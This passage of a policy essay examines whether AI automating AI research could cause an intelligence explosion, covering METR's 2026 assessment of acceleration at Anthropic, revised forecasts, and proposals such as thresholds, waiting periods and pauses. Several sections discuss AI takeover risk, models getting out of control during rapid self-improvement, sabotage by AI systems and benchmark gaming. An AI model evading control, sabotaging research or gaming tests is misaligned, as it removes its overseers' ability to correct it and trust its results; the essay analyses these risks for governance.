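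Whitfill and Cunningham name a different number as the most uncertain, the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress. Both numbers matter, but a better estimate of efficiency growth seems more likely to settle the software question first. Switching from one published estimate of efficiency growth to another lowers the required gain per point from 42 to 7 per cent, which is enough by itself to reverse the conclusion. Efficiency growth is also easier to measure, because laboratories know how much computing they used to train each model, although outsiders have had only rough estimates since 2024.

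*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, is more confident about the software loop. It points out that only thousands of people now do research on frontier AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Based on preliminary evidence, it considers this enough to overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Whether it is enough still depends on efficiency and experimental compute, and the calibrations here put efficiency close to the borderline.

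If chips can improve too, software efficiency loses most of its importance, as the table of research shares shows. The outcome then depends on whether AI can do chip research and how long factories take to use the results. Economic growth depends most on how much output rises when AI gets more capable, and Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence of the size of this effect.

Laboratories could provide some of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing, which would show directly how well one can replace the other. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

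## Autumn 2026: measured acceleration inside a laboratory and the revised forecasts

Until November 2026, most estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI research came from the laboratories or from outsiders using public data. METR then published an assessment based on internal data from Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

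This is the best evidence so far that the software feedback loop has started to work, and it led several forecasters to shorten their timelines. It is much weaker evidence about whether the loop could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers, which the two sides mostly disagree about.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, and it held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models themselves. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though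 it accepts free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

In its main conclusion, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade, about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team agreed, but not all.

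The evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index like this gives each test a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best explain which models did well on which tests. It can therefore place an old model that took only easy tests on the same scale as a new one that took only hard tests. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

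| Basis of the estimate | New pace relative to the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | about 2 times |

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the second row is wider because an index of ability has no natural unit. Nobody can say for certain whether going from 50 to 60 per cent on a hard test is a bigger gain in ability than going from 90 to 95 per cent on an easy one, and the answer affects whether recent gains look larger than earlier ones. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. All of METR's published estimates are above 1, so the scores support some acceleration,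 but they give little information about its size.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make them a poor comparison. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR also warned that Anthropic's own models might have become overfitted to the tests. METR added that many of the tests were getting too easy to measure further progress well.

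### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, "key intermediate measures" and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check.

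Publishing the missing evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain.

Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it said in its public risk report that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup in the private version, which METR read, and considered this more likely too high than too low. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both organisations used much of the same data.

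### A steeper trend or a single jump

A single large jump in scores can look like faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a steady pace with one jump, when the company introduced Mythos, a new and larger family of models. That jump might have come mostly from the models' size.

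METR had access to unreleased models and dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. The newest internal models continued the steeper trend after Mythos, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published shortly before, to 1.9.

A jump could still be part of the explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data quite well. On that reading, the acceleration was real but smaller.

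The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more serious objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments. Scores on the ordinary Epoch index started rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024. The change came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate then, but they did by about the same amount in late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later, rather than from coding agents.

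Epoch AI supports the first part of this argument. It found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures of AI capability, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024. But it cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

The objection is persuasive about how Anthropic's acceleration began. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI only by October 2026. But nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate after 2024, so Anthropic's might have done the same without help from AI, and the published scores can't rule this out.

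### How much of the acceleration AI caused

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, which had internal figures for the compute used in each kind of training, confidently ruled out training compute as an alternative explanation for the faster rise in scores. Larger training runs produce better models, but Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025. Growth at an unchanged rate would have kept scores rising at the old pace, so compute could explain the faster rise only if its own growth had sped up.

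The remaining possible explanations are AI, extra staff, extra computing for experiments and better training methods that people would have found anyway. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence for this figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR gave the result little weight.

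AI was mostly helping people rather than working alone. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

A small experiment gives cleaner evidence that better AI speeds up research work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both from Anthropic. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

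Random assignment makes it unlikely that the difference came from better researchers choosing the better model. But the experiment covers only one task, whose result was unusually easy to measure. It also compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It does show one step of the software feedback loop working, since the task was a piece of AI engineering.

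### Who gets the credit for extra computers

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that experimental compute probably grew a great deal. If AI lets researchers program three times as many ideas in a day, a sensible company will buy or free up more computers to test them.

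Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI triples the effective amount of labour and the company triples its experimental compute, progress triples. Measured in logarithms, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and compute for 45 per cent. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent gives 44 per cent for AI and 36 per cent for compute. The remaining 20 per cent comes from other causes.

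The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get more computing power at a constant price per unit. In practice, it would have to outbid other buyers or divert chips from serving its customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, says the price of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI's share to reach 80 per cent. That is a steep increase, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much experimental compute the company added.

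The disagreement is partly about whether to credit AI with the acceleration that came from extra chips. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, METR can reasonably credit AI with the result. Tadepalli's lower figure better estimates what would have happened with a fixed stock of computers. It is also more compatible with the deployment-first view, because customers and investors paid for the extra chips.

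METR did not expect a significant shortage of experimental compute in the next 12 months. This is compatible with Erdil and Barnett's argument that such a shortage would hold automated research back, because they were describing a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, and Tadepalli attributes METR's finding to Anthropic's ability to get more. Doubling the pace is also well within the fivefold limit implied by Erdil and Barnett's preferred elasticity of 0.7.

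### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast.

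The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms, and only the algorithms sped up. If each had been contributing half of the growth, algorithmic progress would have to triple for the total to double. If algorithms had been contributing two-thirds, it would have to rise 2.5-fold. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
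2. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and experimental compute grows no faster than before, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or between 4 and 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the same speed-up in labour achieves less after several months. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about 10.

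Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. The figure is close to the 12 times in the Slack polls, but it depends heavily on the second step. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and compute, labour would have to speed up by 5 to 26 times. If experimental compute had grown as fast as effective labour, as Tadepalli suggests, 2 to 3 times would be enough. Cotra says a figure substantially above or below 10 is plausible.

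Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, had argued for a more modest figure in July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. According to METR's *Notes* page, Kwa concluded that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher could do.

### Whether the acceleration compounds

Cotra then considers what happens if better AI speeds up researchers further, and they produce better AI even sooner. On what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation, this feedback loop would lead to superintelligence within a year.

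One doubling isn't enough to show that this is happening. The table divides progress into blocks, each equal to two years of progress at the old pace. Anthropic completed about one block in the year to October 2026. The rows show three ways the pace could change afterwards.

| Pace in successive blocks | First block | Second | Third | Fourth | Time for the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 months |
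| Rises by less each time (2, 3, 3.5, 3.75) | 12 months | 8 | 7 | 6 | 21 months |
| Doubles each time (2, 4, 8, 16) | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 10.5 months |

All three rows have the same first year, the only one METR could measure. The first row would be a lasting improvement but not an explosion. The last row resembles Cotra's extrapolation, with six years' worth of progress in under 11 months.

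Even the first row requires a large contribution from AI, because ideas get harder to find. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year. At those rates, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would mean increasing efficiency ninefold each year, which would require research effort to grow ninefold too. If hiring and new chips still triple research effort each year, AI has to triple it again. With labour making up half of research effort, AI would have to increase researchers' productivity a further ninefold each year, so a tenfold speed-up in October 2026 would have to become ninetyfold a year later.

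This makes it quite plausible that the pace will fall back. It also means that the software feedback loop would have to be strong for Anthropic to still be progressing at twice its old pace in late 2027 without much more experimental compute. A tenfold speed-up would already be large compared with the fourfold one Cunningham and colleagues used when they found the feedback too weak to sustain itself.

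The ninetyfold figure depends on the assumed returns to research, however. If returns are higher, AI would have to supply less. Mowshowitz gives weight to METR's finding that there were no strong diminishing returns or other obstacles to further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. A 12-month outlook also can't show whether the loop would continue for the several more doublings that an explosion requires.

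### Naam's question

Two months before METR's report, Ramez Naam asked "Where's the intelligence explosion?" in an essay on the exponentially rising cost of faster progress. METR's result partly answers him. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, so the company did not pay for the extra progress with bigger training runs. But the cost may have moved into research. Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that the top tenth of its researchers by AI use each went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million per researcher.

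A sevenfold increase in a few months fits Naam's argument, since AI labour is replacing human labour but isn't free. It could also mean that the agents had become so useful that researchers wanted far more of them. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how fast progress rose with how fast total research spending rose, including the computing for agents and experiments. Anthropic has these figures for its own research. Until a laboratory publishes such figures, Naam's objection remains a good reason not to assume that the acceleration pays for itself, but not a reason to doubt the acceleration METR measured.

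Neither the assessment nor the objection says much about the economy, since METR considers the connection between well-specified tasks and broader abilities uncertain.

### AI 2027 and its multipliers

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 gave the most detailed prediction of how a research loop would unfold. The project first estimated how long people would take to reach superintelligence by improving software alone, without AI's help or more computing power. Its median estimate was well over a century, according to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The project then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at each stage.

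| Stage | Speed-up of AI research |
|---|---|
| When the authors wrote | 1.03 to 1.3 times |
| AI reaches top scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering | 1.05 to 1.6 times |
| Superhuman coder | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times |

The scenario reaches superintelligence within a few years only because of these multipliers. By Amdahl's law, the later multiplier of 25 is possible only if training runs, experiments and anything else that AI can't speed up take no more than 4 per cent of the original research time. For the multiplier of 250, the limit is 0.4 per cent.

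Cotra's estimate of a 2 to 3 times speedup in algorithmic progress falls between the second and third stages. Mowshowitz calculates that this puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. That supports the early part of the forecast, which many people had thought too fast. However, the early stages could come on time even if bottlenecks prevented the later ones.

### Who changed their minds

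When METR's report appeared, Cotra wrote that it pointed to much shorter timelines than *AI 2027* and most other outside forecasts had projected. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts later that month. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, said on Patel's podcast at the end of November that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thought progress would probably accelerate a lot after that.

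According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz had not expected so many informed people to be surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more in a report on its Opus 5.5 model.

Earlier forecasts had also put full automation much later. A model that Kwa published in February 2026, described on METR's *Notes* page, predicted that AI would automate 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032. In November the writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads, and projected near-complete automation by the end of 2027. This assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than a smooth curve suggests. METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the central parts of training is a reason to doubt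 that assumption.

Patel's forecast changed the most. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason was progress in mathematics, together with the argument that AI research, like mathematics, has clear tests of success. METR's report was another reason.

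Erdil's forecast has changed less. In March 2025 Erdil and Barnett called a software-only intelligence explosion unlikely. Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel in November 2026 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of one within three years. Erdil meant roughly ten years of progress in six months, with no additional computers and little new real-world data. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent.

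| Forecaster | Event | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Near-complete automation of Anthropic's research | plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Explosion leading to AI better than any human expert before 2029 | over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | around 20% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
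| Erdil | Full automation | median of 2040 |

Erdil's median of 2040 is compatible with a roughly one-in-five chance of an explosion in the 2020s if the future depends largely on the software loop. The loop could take off and transform everything within a few years. If it doesn't, further progress has to wait for chips, data and experience of real work, and full automation could take well over a decade.

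Kokotajlo also disagrees about the second possibility. Erdil treats the shortage of real-world data as a limit, while Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses, such as needing so much data, to disappear quickly once automated research speeds up. METR's assessment provides little evidence about this because it didn't measure how fast models learn unfamiliar jobs or how much data they need.

Patel had planned the conversation as a debate but found that Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on far more than expected, including that probabilities of 20 and 50 per cent were both high enough to require serious planning. They differ more sharply about 2027, when Kokotajlo expects superintelligence and Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games.

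## How safety and governance priorities differ between the two views

People on each side may fear the same disasters, but they would direct the next year's money and political effort differently. Those who expect research to come first worry most about developments inside a few companies, where AI could improve enormously before customers or voters noticed. The others, who expect deployment to come first, worry more about workplaces, products and public services, where mistakes and job losses would be visible early.

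| | If research comes first | If deployment comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Where trouble starts | Inside a few laboratories | In workplaces, products and public services |
| Early warning | Models improve faster, and AI does more of the research | Layoffs, accidents and lawsuits |
| Time to react | Possibly months | Probably years |
| Priorities | Reporting on internal use, outside measurement of research speed, security of model weights, limits on pace | Product rules, liability, income support, resilience |

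(Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model.)

Most consumer protection starts when a company sells something. On the research-first view, that may be too late, since a laboratory could use its best model for months to build the next one without selling either. The scope of a law therefore matters as much as its content. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules for developers that train a model with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a laboratory with no customers, which a sales test alone would exclude.

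Liability suits the deployment-first view better. If an AI bookkeeper ruins a small firm, the firm can sue, and that threat gives developers a reason to be careful. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat adds little reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would be several times the company's assets. Dario Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants AI companies to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, but he doesn't think liability is enough without regulation.

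Income support is also more urgent if AI automates ordinary jobs first, though its design matters. Briggs found that earlier automation displaced workers mainly in recessions. If AI follows that pattern, payments that rise automatically with unemployment would reach people sooner than a scheme that requires applicants to prove AI took their jobs.

### Whether public opinion will shift in time

In March 2025 Erdil and Barnett advised governments not to assume that public opinion about AI would stay roughly the same until AI transformed the world, because they expected waves of layoffs to shift opinion before then. If they are right, policies that look politically impossible now could become possible while there is still time to use them.

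Fear of catastrophe moved AI politics in 2026 more than worry about jobs did. Worry about jobs peaked in the spring and then cooled, and the mass layoffs didn't come. Attention surged more in September, after several Anthropic employees wrote that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes "a tsunami of media attention", though he thinks the employees were wrong because nobody knows how to build such machines. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump.

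Erdil and Barnett were right that AI could become a major political issue before it had transformative effects, but so far wrong about why. The cause affects which laws people ask for. Voters who have lost their jobs would probably want income support, whereas people who fear extinction want limits on AI labs. The main proposals that autumn were for such limits.

A burst of media attention also falls well short of the "profound shift" in opinion that Erdil and Barnett predicted, so their forecast could still come true in its original form. But relying on it is risky because of the timing. In the interview with Patel, Paul Christiano gives roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. In that case, the layoffs that were supposed to change people's minds would come too late, or at the same time as all the other changes.

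Acting before most people have noticed much also carries a risk, because a pause without public support might not last long. In Patel's debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, one participant said, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

### Normal technology, and danger without an explosion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known policy case against preparing mainly for superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They share the deployment-first focus on ordinary use but expect AI to spread much more slowly than Erdil and Barnett do. They still consider AI important and, as Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, place it in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical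 breakthroughs, not as a separate species.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help under most forecasts of AI's future, because experts disagree so much that a government would be unwise to bet on one. They call this approach resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm when something goes wrong and to recover from it. It includes better defences against hacking and more technical expertise in government. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, because society would then depend on those few and be unprepared if the technology spread anyway. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

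Resilience works well against frequent, survivable harms but poorly against a harm that happens once and can't be undone. Banks, for example, learned to stop card fraud because they saw so much of it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow adoption to give institutions time to learn. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast doesn't contradict that, since hospitals can be slow to adopt even a rapidly improving technology. But slow adoption by hospitals gives no protection against a hacker with a powerful model, or against a model that a laboratory uses on its own research, because neither danger requires anyone else to adopt the technology.

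In his November 2026 essay on the intelligence explosion, Noah Smith argues that AI can be dangerous whether or not there is an explosion. That is clearly true of some threats. An AI that can guide a small group through making a pathogen is just as dangerous after ten years of steady progress as after one year of rapid progress.

Recent events suggest that AI needs safeguards even when it isn't improving itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse that had nothing to do with self-improving AI, and says Anthropic thinks its models may already give significant help to people trying to develop novel weapons. Anthropic used to set its threshold for such weapons at AI that could "significantly help" these people. It has changed the threshold to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and says its models don't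 meet it.

The speed of research still determines how long people have to prepare, though. A country that needs three years to build up its vaccine production has enough time if dangerous AI is five years away, but not if it is one year away. Smith's argument is therefore a good reason to start on defences now, whichever view is right, but a weaker reason to ignore how fast research is going.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

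Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, treats weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research as separate problems. For now, Anthropic applies the threshold for automated research only to AI research. It reasons that AI is already good at this work and that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly.

A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic also counts "dramatic acceleration" as meeting the threshold. This means that its models are improving, or that it expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would have without much help from AI. They must also be improving twice as fast as they ever did before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. Automation must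 plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

"Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing threefold a year, for ninefold growth in total. Doubling that pace means 81-fold growth a year. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27-fold.

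Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work so that AI can search the records for signs of trouble, test its models' behaviour systematically, and have outsiders review its risk reports. It recommends much more for the whole industry. It says developers should be able to argue convincingly that even top-tier states couldn't misuse stolen model weights, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development.

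Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a pledge to stop training a model if the company couldn't be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In a May review, METR agreed with Anthropic that a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very unlikely. METR was persuaded partly by its own tests of the model, and not by Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the early warning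 threshold.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up below 2, but according to Brinsa, it called a higher figure plausible in the private version. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

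A threshold of exactly 2 is hard to use when METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Anthropic could sincerely report for months that it was just below the threshold, while anyone else who read its private figures put it just above. The baseline is also open to dispute. If the faster progress of late 2025 came from reinforcement learning and not from coding agents, as nostalgebraist suspects, part of it should count as progress without AI's help, and the baseline should be higher.

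Better tests may not settle this soon. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register improvements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The threshold is based on the research-first view. If that view is wrong, Anthropic will have made one of the cheaper mistakes, since the security and record-keeping it paid for are worth having anyway. But the threshold could also create false confidence, because AI could displace millions of workers without doubling the pace of research, and Anthropic would still be below it.

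### Waiting periods and limits on ability

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work in the laboratory with access like an employee's. The law would also pace the frontier of AI and set a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

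The speed limit is a waiting period before a laboratory can use a new model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, although it had said it couldn't slow down alone.

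Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that rapid self-improvement will take six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

The true delay would be even shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. In METR's experiment with the fine-tuning program, people with the newer model were 1.8 times as fast as people with the older one. If every new model sped up all research by the same factor, a laboratory would lose only about six days of work during a 14-day wait.

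The waiting period is another research-first measure that would do little harm if that view is wrong. A laboratory could sell its new model during the wait, so customers would lose almost nothing. Because sales could continue, the wait would do little to slow progress that depends on customers' money. A rival laboratory might buy access to the model and use it for research straight away, unless the law prevented that too.

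On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

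Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems the most serious. Laboratories use reinforcement learning to teach models to carry out long tasks, so a laboratory could make a model far better at hacking without changing its perplexity.

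Altman and Brockman's idea of limiting AI ability depends less on either view than a waiting period does, because the limit would apply however a laboratory had reached that level of ability. It mainly assumes that danger increases with general ability. If AI's worst effects come instead from mediocre systems in millions of workplaces, the limit would hold back better systems without making the mediocre ones safer.

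### A pause on algorithms and a ban on self-improvement

Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover within the next year is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers proceed at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano as believing that racing carries a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

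The proposal puts security first because a later slowdown would depend on it. Suppose a laboratory notices during an intelligence explosion that its models are getting out of control, and wants to stop. If China could steal the weights or the training methods and carry on, stopping would give up the lead without making anyone safer. Christiano also doubts that laboratories' risk assessments are good enough to reveal problems in time.

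The pause wouldn't stop AI progress, because it doesn't cover chips. In Anthropic's example, training compute would still grow threefold a year. Models would keep improving, at half their pace before AI began to help and a quarter of their pace after AI's help had doubled it. Erdil and Barnett expect progress to come mainly from more computing power, so on their view the pause would slow progress less than Christiano hopes.

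Pausing algorithmic research would also be expensive. If algorithms would otherwise have become three times as efficient over a year, developers would need up to three times as much computing as they would have without the pause. Someone on the deployment-first side might still accept that expense, because even Erdil's 10 to 20 per cent chance of a software-only explosion is a large risk to leave unaddressed. Enforcement could be a bigger obstacle than cost, since counting chips is much easier than checking that no laboratory has found a better training method.

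Casar and Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. It would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that in November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

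Such a ban would have to define self-improvement, and its effect would depend heavily on the definition. In August 2026, a ban on fully autonomous research would have prohibited nothing at Anthropic, even though AI was probably about to double the pace of progress there. A ban on any use of AI to build AI would have affected nearly everything, including routine programming.

If the deployment-first view is right, a broad ban would give up much of the value of AI coding tools to prevent an unlikely explosion, and would do nothing for displaced workers. A narrow ban would give up less of that value but might fail to stop the acceleration. Even if the research-first view is right, an American ban would leave foreign laboratories free to continue.

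Eli Lifland (2026), who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. He would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. This plan would do harm if research-first forecasts are wrong, because years of slower AI progress would also slow economic growth and medicine.

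### Measures that fit both views and measures that don't

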